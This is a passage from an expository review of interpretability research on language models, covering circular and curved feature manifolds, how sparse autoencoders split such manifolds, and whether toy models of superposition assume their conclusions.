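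The researchers then asked models questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. For each question, they found a plane in which the starting day or month lay on a circle, moved the activation to the point for another day or month, and set everything outside the plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer. When they also tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended on the point's angle.

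The plane found with the SAE worked nearly as well as one fitted to the task. After the edit, the new answer led the old one by an average of 2.01 logits (the raw scores behind a model's probabilities), compared with 2.58 for the fitted plane. Because the experiment replaced the rest of the activation with its average, it shows that the plane is enough to steer these answers, but not that the models normally use only the plane.

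Seven unrelated features could also happen to sit in a ring, so the researchers checked whether positions between the days were meaningful. In Mistral, "very early" on a given day lay towards the previous day and "very late" lay towards the next, which is good evidence for a continuous loop. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the weekday questions and 10 of the month questions, so a model can evidently have a circle without being able to do calendar arithmetic.

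### How a Claude model counts characters

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a task in which a model does compute with its curves. Many texts have lines of fixed width, and to predict such text, a model must know when the next word won't fit. It receives tokens, not characters, so it must work out each line's length. Claude 3.5 Haiku managed this at every width from 15 to 150 characters, usually by the third line.

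The model's average activations for the 150 character counts formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe on an early layer still predicted the number of characters so far almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), so a good linear fit doesn't show that the model keeps the count on a straight line. Ten latents from a dictionary of 10 million covered the curve. Each was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and two or three were active at once, so their strengths together gave the position.

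Deleting the curve's main dimensions seriously harmed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing one count's position on the curve with another's changed whether the model predicted a line break.

A straight line with 150 distinguishable points would need very long vectors at one end, which transformers handle badly. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions. The curve is a compromise that keeps neighbouring counts apart with shorter vectors than the line and only six dimensions.

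A curve also allows a comparison that a straight line does not. Suppose the model stored the current count i and the line width k as lengths along two fixed directions. An attention head compares vectors by a dot product, which would be proportional to i × k. That score rises whenever either number rises, so it cannot single out the case where i is just below k. If the counts lie at angles θ(i) and θ(k) on a circle instead, the head can first rotate one of them by a fixed angle δ:

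score = cos(θ(i) + δ − θ(k))

The score is now highest when i is a fixed amount below k, whatever the line width. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the real, more complicated curves. Before the rotation, the vectors for counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Inside one of these heads, it rose to nearly 1 for counts slightly below the width. One head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets together could.

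Late in the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary through the combined space separated words that fit from those that did not. On real text, a boundary based on the averages ranked line breaks above other tokens 91% of the time.

Gurnee and colleagues consider the latents and the curve two valid descriptions of the same thing. The calculation is a rotation in terms of curves, but in terms of latents it is a large set of interactions between "35 to 55 characters so far", "the last line had 40 to 60" and so on. They call the extra complexity of the latent description a "complexity tax". This complexity is hard to avoid in general, because they could plot the curve only after they knew that the variable was a character count.

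### Why curves form

Some of this geometry may come straight from the statistics of text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, begin with the observation that how often two months appear near each other depends mostly on the interval between them. If one tabulates this for all pairs of months, each row is a shifted copy of the row above. The main axes of such a table are sine and cosine waves. Word embedding models learn the main axes of these tables, so a month at position x in the year, with x running from −1 to 1, gets the coordinates

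a₁cos(πx), a₁sin(πx), a₂cos(2πx), a₂sin(2πx), …

The first two coordinates draw a circle and the rest add ripples. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with the interval, on a scale σ, the size of each wave is proportional to

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + π²n²σ²))

By this formula, the second wave is always at least half as large as the first, so the ripples are not negligible. The predicted shapes matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of language models. The circle of months remained when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because the use of many other words also varies with the time of year. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and derives a sphere for the positions of objects in the night sky.

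This would explain why GPT-2 has circular representations that it cannot use for arithmetic. It also means that finding a curve is not enough to show that a model computes with it, so interventions are better evidence of computation than visualizations.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, ask what the shape of a manifold should reveal about the variable it represents. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between any two. The set can contain a single value, as for "contains Arabic script", or a continuous range, as for colour. They assume that each value has its own direction, that the direction changes smoothly with the value, and that the cosine similarity of nearby directions falls as the distance between their values grows. From these assumptions they prove that the length of a path along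 the manifold is proportional to the length of the corresponding path through the values.

GPT-2's representations of the years of the twentieth century lay along a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but the distances between them did not match the calendar, because recent years were further apart. When Modell and colleagues instead measured time as log(2019 − year), counting back from GPT-2's release, the distances had a correlation of 0.99. They chose this scale after the ordinary calendar had failed, so the fit is weaker evidence than the correlation suggests. In an OpenAI embedding model, the distances between dates of the year had a correlation of 0.97 with those on a plain circular calendar.

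They also explain why a model would store a one-dimensional variable in more dimensions than it needs. Let z run from 0 to 1 over the century. If the model stores only z, every linear readout rises or falls steadily with the year. If the curve also has a coordinate for z², a later neuron can respond most to the mid-1940s by computing 0.9z − z², which peaks at z = 0.45. Each further coordinate lets later layers read more functions of the year in a single step.

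### Sums of averages

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, derive a different geometry from the way attention works. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that add up to 1. The output must therefore lie inside the shape that has those vectors as its corners. The model then adds the outputs of its heads. Fel and colleagues propose that activations in general have this form:

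activation = an average of some animals + an average of some colours + an average of some textures + …

The corners of each shape are called archetypes. A patch of a picture might be represented by the sum of a point near "rabbit" in the first shape, one near "brown" in the second and one near "fluffy" in the third. The set of all such sums is called a Minkowski sum, which gives the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis its name. The hypothesis resembles Peter Gärdenfors's theory of human concepts, in which a concept is a convex region, so anything between two birds is also a bird.

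The researchers looked for this geometry in the vision model DINOv2. A straight line between two patches' activations soon left the region where real activations lie, while a route through neighbouring patches stayed inside it. They also rebuilt activations as averages of archetypes. Ten archetypes per image matched the accuracy of an SAE, but the comparison is uneven because the SAE used one dictionary for all images. The researchers describe these results as "compatible evidence, not proof". The outputs of attention have this form even in an untrained network, so the derivation does not show that the corners mean anything.

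If the account is right, steering along a direction should work while the activation approaches an archetype, then fail once the activation passes it and leaves the region of valid activations. Moving towards the archetype and stopping there would avoid the problem.

### What an SAE does to a curve

An SAE can only add up fixed directions, so it has to approximate a curve with several of them. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways it can do this. In the case of the weekdays:

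- **Capture:** a few latents span the plane of the circle, and the same small group reconstructs every day.
- **Shattering:** each latent covers one stretch of the circle, such as a single day, and is silent elsewhere.
- **Dilution:** many latents overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole circle.

The sparsity penalty pushes an SAE away from capturing a manifold with a small set of latents. An SAE can reconstruct a circle of radius 1 exactly by using the two nearest latents for each point. The average penalty is then 1.27 with four latents (one for each end of two axes), 1.05 with eight, and 1.01 with 24. Adding more latents keeps lowering the penalty, though by less each time.

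In Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, this becomes a problem of dividing up a limited dictionary. If feature i is present on a share pᵢ of inputs and receives nᵢ latents, the total loss is

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

where L is the loss on one feature. A simple on/off feature needs one latent and gains nothing from a second. A manifold may keep gaining, and if it is common enough, a small gain on it can be worth more than a first latent for a rare feature.

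Suppose the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on each feature falls as n^−β, where n is the number of latents assigned to it. When β is smaller than α, the number of features that a dictionary of N latents finds grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times larger finds about five times as many features. In a simulation with one manifold among ordinary features, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because most of its latents went to the manifold.

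Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave this way. In their experiments, SAEs kept using more latents on hollow spheres, where every point has the same length. When the lengths varied, the SAEs stopped at about two latents per dimension. The encoder is a likely reason, since a threshold that selects a narrow arc of a small circle selects a wider arc of a large one. Lengths do vary in GPT-2's circles, which makes the worst case less likely. If thousands of latents covered one manifold, one would also expect many of them to be nearly parallel, but Michaud and colleagues did not find many such latents in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

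Bhalla and colleagues tested five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and found dilution. The reconstruction of a typical manifold kept improving as they added latents, well past the number of dimensions the manifold occupied. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents for the decade and others for the final digit, which were active once every ten years. This resembles a factored code, though it is unclear whether the model represents years that way or the SAEs impose that structure.

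In synthetic data with known manifolds, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) captured the manifolds best when it used about as many latents at a time as the data required. It shattered the manifolds when it used fewer and diluted them when it used more. Low reconstruction error therefore does not show that a dictionary has found the right units.

These results give a geometric explanation for some familiar complaints about SAEs. Two dictionaries for the same model may differ because they divide the same curve at different points. Steering with one latent may fail because it pushes the activation off the curve. The results also make a large dictionary weaker evidence for a large number of features, but it is still some evidence, since even the simulated dictionary that wasted 97% of its latents found 3 million features.

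### Olah's amendment

An early version of Engels and colleagues' paper prompted Olah's revised definition of linearity, which requires addition and scaling but allows features of several dimensions. Olah notes in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for July 2024 that the scaling rule restricts which manifolds count as linear. Moving along a ray from zero may change only how strongly the feature is present, so a change in meaning requires a change in angle. GPT-2's circles satisfy this rule because their radius tracks intensity, which makes the full shape a cone, but a number line on which a longer vector means a larger number violates it.

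Treating manifolds as the unit of representation keeps most of what interpretability researchers use. The ray for "Tuesday" is still a direction, so researchers can probe for it and steer with it. The change also keeps superposition, which Engels and colleagues restate as the claim that an activation is a sum of many sparse, irreducible features in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Modell and colleagues likewise assume that manifolds share space in this way.

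The amendment gives up the idea that a feature is one direction with one strength. Olah notes that if every ray on a manifold counted as a feature, there would be infinitely many. If the whole manifold counts as one feature, comparing the number of features with the number of dimensions no longer shows whether there is superposition. For example, a layer of 1,000 dimensions could have 300 manifolds that need six dimensions each. It would have fewer features than dimensions, but the manifolds would need 1,800 dimensions in total and so would have to overlap. Bhalla and colleagues define superposition by the total number of dimensions the manifolds need, which makes the hypothesis a different claim from the original.

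Overlap between vectors is also harder to interpret on a manifold, because it can reflect either similarity or interference. The vectors for Monday and Tuesday overlap because the days are similar, whereas the original hypothesis treats overlap as a source of error. Jake Mendel has used the order of the weekdays to argue that superposition leaves out the geometry of features. Both kinds of overlap can occur within one manifold. On the character-count curve, the similarities between distant counts alternate between negative and positive, a pattern that Gurnee and colleagues identify with interference.

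The Minkowski account does not fit even the amended hypothesis. It keeps addition, but the weights in each average must add up to 1, so doubling the vector for "rabbit" cannot make "rabbit" twice as intense.

Olah also asks what separates a manifold from a collection of one-dimensional features that tend to occur together. Garg favours the collection in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Garg took twelve latents for months from a dictionary of 131,000, ignored their directions, and plotted only how strongly each was active. The geometric structure still appeared, so it can arise from which features occur together, even if their directions are unrelated. But an SAE that divided up a circular manifold would produce the same pattern of activity. The rotation in Claude 3.5 Haiku is better evidence for a manifold, because it acts on the directions and the same operation works for every line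 width.

### How common manifolds are

Engels and colleagues found only a handful of interpretable circles and could not tell whether others were absent or their method had missed them. Later results suggest that it missed some. Bhalla and colleagues compared ways of grouping latents for colours, days and temperature. Grouping by similarity of direction failed to separate the three. A statistical model separated them by estimating which latents are active together and which exclude each other, after accounting for the rest of the dictionary. Applied to a full dictionary, the model recovered manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements.

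The initial evidence for the conclusion that manifolds are "ubiquitous" came from concepts chosen because they vary continuously, in sentences where little else changed, so it cannot show what share of a model's features are manifolds. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) comes closer to a survey, using dictionaries whose latents can each cover several dimensions. In one layer of Qwen 3.5, five dimensions were enough for most latents of one type. Much of the structure was one-dimensional, with a long tail of more complicated shapes. Another type of latent, with no built-in pressure to use few dimensions, used many, so the result depends partly on the tool.

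Even ordered variables differ in how neatly latents divide them up. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 has one latent for a bracket nesting depth of zero and others that peak at particular depths. The size of numbers took up four or five dimensions, but its latents showed no such orderly pattern.

The packing argument depends most on named things such as people and places, and a manifold may be only part of how a model represents them. Karkada and colleagues read the latitude and longitude of places from word embeddings, but a model also has to distinguish neighboring towns, which have nearly the same coordinates.

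## Do the toy models assume what they conclude?

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so it is hard to tell whether the model has more features than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2022 toy models by choosing the features themselves. This leaves little doubt that their networks use superposition, but a critic can object that the experimenters built the conclusion into the set-up.

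### The 2022 model

The input x is a list of n numbers, each of which is one feature. A feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The network has to squeeze the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. The network writes features with W and reads them with the same matrix transposed, and b is a learned offset for each output. Training minimises the average, over many inputs, of

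I₁(x₁ − x′₁)² + I₂(x₂ − x′₂)² + … + Iₙ(xₙ − x′ₙ)²

where each I is a fixed weight for how important the feature is.

The smallest interesting case is the earlier one of two equally important features in one dimension, except that an active feature's strength now varies. With W = [1, 0], the network keeps the first feature and drops the second. The first output is then exact, and the best constant guess for the second is its mean, p/2. The loss is the second feature's variance:

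p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4

With W = [1, −1], the features share the dimension. The hidden value is x₁ − x₂, and with b = 0 the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are exact. If both are active, let s be the smaller of the two values. The larger feature comes out too low by s, and the smaller one comes out as zero, which is also an error of s. The total squared error is 2s². For two random values between 0 and 1, the average of s² is

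∫ t² × 2(1 − t) dt from 0 to 1 = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6

Both features are active with probability p², so the loss from sharing is p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3. Sharing therefore beats dropping when

p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, which means p < 4/7

The true threshold is a little higher, because training can improve on W = [1, −1]. Making both weights slightly larger in magnitude already raises it from 0.57 to about 0.58. At p = 1%, dropping has about 99 times as much error as sharing.

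The same calculation works when the second feature is less important than the first. If the first has importance 1 and the second has importance I, sharing a dimension gives a lower loss when p < 4I/(2 + 5I). A feature one tenth as important as its partner is therefore worth storing only if it is active less than 16% of the time. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each combination of sparsity and importance, and found the three outcomes they had predicted by comparing such losses: a feature gets its own dimension, shares one, or is not stored. The transitions between these outcomes are abrupt.

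The exact threshold depends on choices that have little to do with superposition, as four versions of the two-feature case show:

| Value of an active feature | Output for a dropped feature | Loss from sharing | Loss from dropping | Sharing wins when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | Zero | 2p² | p | p < 1/2 |
| Always 1 | Its mean | 2p² | p − p² | p < 1/3 |
| Random, 0 to 1 | Zero | p²/3 | p/3 | p < 1 |
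| Random, 0 to 1 | Its mean | p²/3 | p/3 − p²/4 | p < 4/7 |

In every version, the loss from dropping a rare feature is roughly proportional to p, while the loss from sharing is proportional to p². Sharing must therefore give a lower loss once the features are rare enough.

Larger models produced patterns that the experimenters had not planned. A network with two dimensions for five features of differing importance kept only the two most important when trained on dense inputs, and placed them at right angles. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, features often formed small groups, such as opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra, with each group at right angles to the others.

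The ReLU explains much of this. When only feature i is active, at strength 1, its interference with the other outputs costs

the sum, over every other feature j, of Iⱼ × ReLU(wⱼ · wᵢ + bⱼ)²

A negative overlap adds no error here, because the ReLU turns it into zero. A slightly negative offset b also removes small positive overlaps. Training therefore pushes directions apart, much as electric charges on a sphere repel each other.

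### The circularity charge

Before training, Elhage and colleagues supplied the list of features, required a linear encoding, drew the features independently and made them sparse. They also put a ReLU on the output, set reconstruction of the input as the objective, and made the layer too narrow to give each feature its own dimension. Training then determined when features shared dimensions and how their directions were arranged.

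Critics object that the toy model's setup already contains the hypothesis. If a network has to rebuild n sparse features from m numbers, and m is smaller than n, it is hardly surprising that the network learns to represent more than m features. The objection matters because much later work builds on the toy model's result. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, describe sparse autoencoders as growing out of a hypothesis that researchers verified in a toy setting and then scaled up, and they recommend this sequence as a pattern for future interpretability research.

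The charge that the toy models assume their conclusion goes too far if it means that no other result was possible, because removing the ReLU changes the result. In the two-feature case, the outputs for W = [1, −1] become x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, so each feature always interferes with the other. Even with the best offsets, the loss is 2(p/3 − p²/4), which is twice the loss from dropping a feature, no matter how sparse the features are. Elhage and colleagues trained linear networks on the same inputs, and these never used superposition.

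Features can share dimensions only if the toy model has some nonlinearity, but it doesn't have to be a ReLU. When a group at Redwood Research replicated the experiments, it found that the boundaries between the three outcomes looked quite different with other activation functions. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) studies a model with a quadratic activation, in which features can share dimensions only if their distribution has heavy enough tails. According to Shi and colleagues, the condition for features with mean zero is that E[f⁴]/E[f²]² exceeds 3, its value for a bell curve. For a feature that equals 1 or −1 with total probability p and is otherwise zero, the ratio is 1/p, so sharing becomes possible below p = 1/3. This model tends to form one large block of overlapping directions, whereas the ReLU model forms small shapes.

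The experimenters varied sparsity, and superposition disappeared when features were dense. Independence matters less than it may seem, because the loss from sharing a dimension depends on how often both features are active. For two sparse features, W = [1, −1] still gives a lower loss than dropping one or storing their average, as long as each is active less than 4/7 of the time when the other is active. Correlations do change how the directions are arranged.

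*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested the ReLU model without a shortage of dimensions, training it with 20 features and 20 dimensions at seven levels of sparsity. After 1,500 training steps, 82% of features seemed to be in superposition when each was zero 99% of the time, although every feature could have had its own dimension. The overlap vanished after 8,000 steps. The shorter run had been too short because rare features appear in few training batches, so the network learns them slowly. With 40 features, superposition appeared even at moderate sparsity.

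Bal also found that the tidy shapes disappear in the most extreme case, with 160 features in 20 dimensions and each feature zero 99% of the time. Every feature overlapped slightly with very many others. By Elhage and colleagues' measure, each feature had an average of about 0.11 of a dimension to itself, close to the 0.125 that an equal split would give. If language models do have very many rare features, this even spread is probably a better guide to them than the pentagon. Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry might be partly peculiar to their model.

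The charge is right about the two remaining assumptions, the linear encoding and the list of features. The formula h = Wx forces the network to encode its input linearly, so the results cannot support the linear representation hypothesis in either its weak or its strong form. Elhage and colleagues expected networks mostly to avoid nonlinear codes but left the question open. They suggested testing it with multilayer encoders and decoders connected by a very narrow layer.

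Whether a toy model needs superposition depends on which features the experimenter lists. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, the experimenter could supply either the six factors or the nine conjunctions as inputs. A six-dimensional layer has enough dimensions to represent each factor separately, but not each conjunction. A network trained on the factors could therefore avoid superposition, while one trained on the conjunctions would have to use it or lose information, even though both lists describe the same objects. The toy model cannot help decide between sparse features and factored codes, because the experimenter makes that choice when defining the input x.

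### Neurons that share by accident

Elhage and colleagues thought the best evidence for their model's relevance was that it reproduced known facts about real neurons. For instance, later layers of the vision model Inception v1 have more polysemantic neurons than early ones. Later layers presumably detect rarer things, and in the toy model rarer features lead to more sharing of neurons. But earlier examples showed that neurons can also become polysemantic for other reasons, which weakens this evidence.

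In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues show that random initialization can also give a neuron several meanings, even when the network has ample neurons for every feature. Their model is similar to the ReLU autoencoder but adds a penalty that pushes each feature towards a single neuron. At the start of training, each feature is by chance slightly better aligned with one neuron than with the rest. Training strengthens this alignment until only that neuron represents the feature. If two features start out best aligned with the same neuron, it may end up representing both.

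With n features and m neurons, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the two features in each pair have a 1/m chance of starting out closest to the same neuron. In about half of these cases the two weights have opposite signs, so the ReLU can prevent the features from interfering, and training does not push them onto different neurons. The expected number of accidental polysemantic neurons is therefore roughly n²/4m, which is 64 for 256 features in 256 neurons and 4 for 256 features in 4,096 neurons. The formula fitted the experimental results well.

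Each of these pairs has the same arrangement as W = [1, −1] in the worked case, but here the network had room to separate the features. An opposite pair therefore does not by itself show that a network ran out of dimensions. However, Lecomte and colleagues trained their network on one feature at a time, so sharing a neuron never caused an error. If features sometimes coincided, sharing would add p²/3 per pair to the expected loss, and separate neurons would add nothing. Training would then push the network to undo the accidental sharing, though only very weakly for rare features. Bal's networks, which had independent features and no extra penalty, eventually separated such pairs.

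How far this applies to a language model depends on how long training takes to separate features that occur once in a million tokens. Bal's first run shows that accidental overlap can look like superposition for a long time. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* presents the accidental account as compatible with the usual one, and both could be true of the same network. But the two accounts imply different effects of width. By the formula above, doubling the number of neurons while keeping the features fixed would halve the number of accidental cases, whereas sharing caused by a lack of space should end once there is enough room for every feature.

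### Storing features and computing with them

A network that only reconstructs its input doesn't compute anything with its features, so Elhage and colleagues also trained a model to output the absolute value of each feature. It had 40 hidden neurons for 100 features with values between −1 and 1. Computing |x| exactly takes two neurons, one for ReLU(x) and one for ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features if no neuron is shared. In the trained models, each neuron responded to a single feature when inputs were dense and to many features when inputs were very sparse.

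Toy Models of Superposition describes one of the tricks its models use. A neuron reads feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, then writes to A's output with weight ½ and to B's with weight 2. If A equals 1, the neuron's value is 2, which adds the correct 1 to A's output but a false 4 to B's. If B equals −1, the neuron's value is ½, which adds the correct 1 to B's output and only a false ¼ to A's. Most of the interference therefore runs from A to B's output, and a second neuron cancels it by strongly suppressing that output whenever A is positive. If this pushes the output below zero, the final ReLU sets it to zero.

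Hänni and colleagues showed mathematically in 2024 how far computation of this kind could go. They devised a layer that computes, for every pair of yes-or-no features, whether both are present (their AND). As Shi and colleagues explain, each neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs and subtracts 1, so it responds only if at least two of its inputs are active. A later layer computes whether features 3 and 8, for example, are both present by averaging the neurons connected to both. Other active pairs also activate some of these neurons, but few do if the features are sparse.

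The same work extends this to whole circuits of logic gates. Suppose a circuit is n gates wide and no more than k of them are active at once. A network can imitate it with a width of about n^(2/3) × k², ignoring constants and logarithms, and twice the circuit's depth. Every second layer reduces the accumulated interference. For a fixed k, a network 10,000 neurons wide could imitate a circuit about a million gates wide on nearly all inputs. The argument for circuits is so far a proof sketch, but it is the closest thing to a mathematical basis for the idea that trained networks imitate much larger sparse ones.

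Computing still takes far more neurons than storing, as Adler and Shavit proved in 2024 by counting possible tasks. Suppose a network must compute any list of d ANDs in any order, depending on its weights. There are d! possible orders, so the weights need at least log₂(d!) bits to specify one. A layer connecting 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others has a million weights. If each weight holds one bit, d cannot exceed about 68,000. This is 68 times the width, so the proof allows a lot of superposition, but far less than the exponential number of features that a layer can store. The limit applies to a design that must handle every order, and a particular task may need fewer neurons.

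These constructions are also far too large to be practical. For a million features, the bound on the width of the AND layer contains a factor of about 25 billion. The layer still has fewer neurons than there are pairs of features (about 500 billion), but no trained network resembles it.

Whether training finds such solutions is a separate question, and one toy experiment on it turned out to be misleading. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. Its loss was lower than if it had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that it computed more functions than it had neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, Bhagat and colleagues later showed that the set-up had accidentally mixed a little of each feature into the targets for the others, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

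Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained the network on the clean task. With squared error, it handled half the features and ignored the other half. With errors raised to the fourth power, which penalizes large errors much more, it handled all 100. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. In every pair of features they tested, moving the first feature's activity pattern to the second feature's neurons made the second feature's output the strongest. So computation in superposition can arise through training, but it may depend on the loss function as well as on sparsity and a shortage of neurons, although squared error was enough in the absolute-value model.

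Finding a computed feature in a network does not show that the network uses it. Hänni and colleagues proved that a suitable layer makes every pairwise AND readable even with random weights, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√m. A probe for "red and square" could therefore succeed on a network that had never learned anything about red squares.

### Existence proofs and predictions

Defenders can accept most of the circularity charge and reply that the toy models were meant only as an existence proof. Templeton and colleagues say the models show that superposition "definitely occurs in at least some situations". Before 2022, it was reasonable to doubt that gradient descent would find such codes at all, since a linear network never does. The toy models removed that doubt, whether or not their assumptions hold elsewhere, and at least three outside groups replicated the basic results.

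A second reply is that a toy model is justified by the predictions it makes about real networks. The best-developed example is *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), which starts from the fact that random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. If a network stores nearly all its features along such directions, the loss from interference should be proportional to 1/m, so doubling the width m should halve it. The theory therefore predicts an exponent of 1, and the measured exponent for open language models was 0.91 ± 0.04. At the measured value, doubling the width would cut this part of the loss by 47%.

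That is a good match for such a simple theory, but it concerns a part of the model where the toy assumptions are nearly true by design. The analysis treats each token as a feature and looks at the final layer, which has one vector per token. The list of tokens is known and is much longer than the layer is wide, so the vectors must overlap. In the middle layers, where researchers use sparse autoencoders, they don't know what the features are or whether there are more of them than dimensions. Other processes might also produce a similar exponent.

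Evidence for other predictions is mixed or missing. In the toy models, vulnerability to adversarial examples (inputs with small changes chosen to cause errors) more than tripled as superposition formed, which suggests that training a network to resist them should reduce superposition. Shi and colleagues report conflicting evidence from larger networks. One study found that sparse autoencoders reconstruct more robust image models more accurately, as might be expected if those models contain less superposition, but another found that the effective number of features can rise with robustness. Both studies used indirect measures of superposition. Elhage and colleagues also predicted less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their neurons for each token, but Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this.

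The toy models support the claim that training can lead a network to superposition if it needs many sparse features, encodes them linearly and has too few dimensions. They cannot show that a language model meets those conditions. Elhage and colleagues listed as an open question whether anyone could estimate how rare and how important a real model's features are. Applying a threshold like p < 4/7 would require such estimates. A dictionary gives a frequency for each latent, but these are the frequencies of the model's features only if the latents match those features.

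## Does the arrangement of feature directions carry information?

In 2024, Jake Mendel argued in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* that the arrangement of feature directions in language models matters a great deal, and that even a perfect list of features would leave out part of what a layer represents. In the toy models, feature directions overlap because the layer has too few dimensions to keep them apart, and the overlap causes errors. If language models work the same way, it should hardly matter which features have similar directions.

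### Mendel's test

Under Mendel's test, a person understands an activation space if they can describe it in terms they understand, and someone else can use the description to build a space that works equally well. A researcher with an SAE might offer a list of 100 million labelled features and explain that every activation is a weighted sum of the active features' directions. The researcher would say that any nearly perpendicular set of feature directions will do. A more careful researcher would also describe the correlations between features and treat the rest of the arrangement as random.

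Mendel claims that the rebuilt space would be worse than the original even if the SAE had no reconstruction error and every label was exact. The right features would be active on each text, but their directions would be arranged incorrectly. The researcher could fix this by supplying the SAE's decoder matrix, but Mendel rules that out because nobody understands what the matrix contains, so supplying it would explain as little as supplying the model's own weights.

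Mendel's main example is the circle of weekdays. He is not surprised that the seven directions are similar, but thinks their order needs explaining. He also points to maps of latents made with UMAP, a method that flattens high-dimensional vectors into a picture and tries to keep neighbours together. If the latents' labels captured all the information, the maps should look random, but they show rich structure. Mendel suspects that there are many more such shapes that are harder to find. A circle in a plane is easy to see, and researchers already knew to look for circles from work on modular addition.

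It is less clear what a model would lose if the days of the week were arranged differently. If each day had its own direction, perpendicular to the others, moving two days ahead would still be a linear operation. But the days would take up seven dimensions instead of two. Tuesday would also be no closer to Wednesday than to Saturday, so what later layers learned about Tuesday would not carry over to Monday or Wednesday.

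Mendel sees three possible outcomes. Researchers may find a separate explanation for each circle, cluster or other shape. They may instead find a general theory of arrangement that supplements superposition. One candidate is a tree that links broad latents to the narrower ones they split into, though a tree does not easily explain a circle. Or a new theory may replace superposition and explain the success of SAEs as a side effect, perhaps because SAEs pick up clusters in a space organised in some other way. Mendel gives this last outcome substantial probability.

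### Rebuilding activations in GPT-2

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, ran a test similar to Mendel's. They moved an activation in an early layer of GPT-2 towards a target in small steps, and recorded the step at which the final layer changed most abruptly. That step was 41 on average when the target was another real activation, and 52 when it was a random point from a distribution with the same mean and covariance.

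They then built targets out of SAE latents. In one version, they replaced each active latent with another active about as often, and kept the strengths the same. The abrupt change came at step 50, so these targets behaved much more like random points than like real activations. In another version, they also matched how similar each latent's direction was to that of the strongest latent, and the change came at step 43. Part of this improvement arose because these targets were closer to the starting point.

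Real activations also sit on plateaus, where small disturbances have little effect on the final layer. The synthetic activations had less pronounced plateaus, even with matched similarities.

The experiment shows that an arbitrary set of latents imitates an activation poorly. This is consistent with the superposition hypothesis, since features that never occur together in text need not work together in a model. Matching the similarities between directions may have helped partly by selecting latents that do occur together. The experiment also left the SAE's directions unchanged. A full version of Mendel's test would keep the same features active on each text and change their directions.

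### How overlap can help

Mendel's allowance for correlations may already cover his examples. The overlaps between a set of vectors determine their arrangement, apart from a rotation of the whole set. If overlaps follow correlations, someone who knows the correlations can rebuild the arrangement. Mendel was unsure whether a large table of correlations counts as something a person understands. For 100 million features, the table would have about 5 quadrillion entries.

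The most developed reply to Mendel's argument is *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, which tests how far feature directions follow correlations in real text. The researchers divided Wikipedia text into chunks of 20 lines or paragraphs and made a list of ones and zeros for each chunk, recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in it. They then trained the ReLU autoencoder from the 2022 toy models to compress and rebuild these lists. The researchers still chose the features, in this case words, but the correlations between them came from the text.

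A small example shows how correlation changes the best arrangement. Suppose two words each appear in a share p of chunks, and when one appears, the other also appears with probability c. If the layer has one dimension for both, the words can have opposite directions, each with length 1, or the same direction, each with length 1/√2.

| Words present | Outputs with opposite directions and a ReLU | Outputs with the same direction |
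|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| First only | 1, 0 | ½, ½ |
| Both | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

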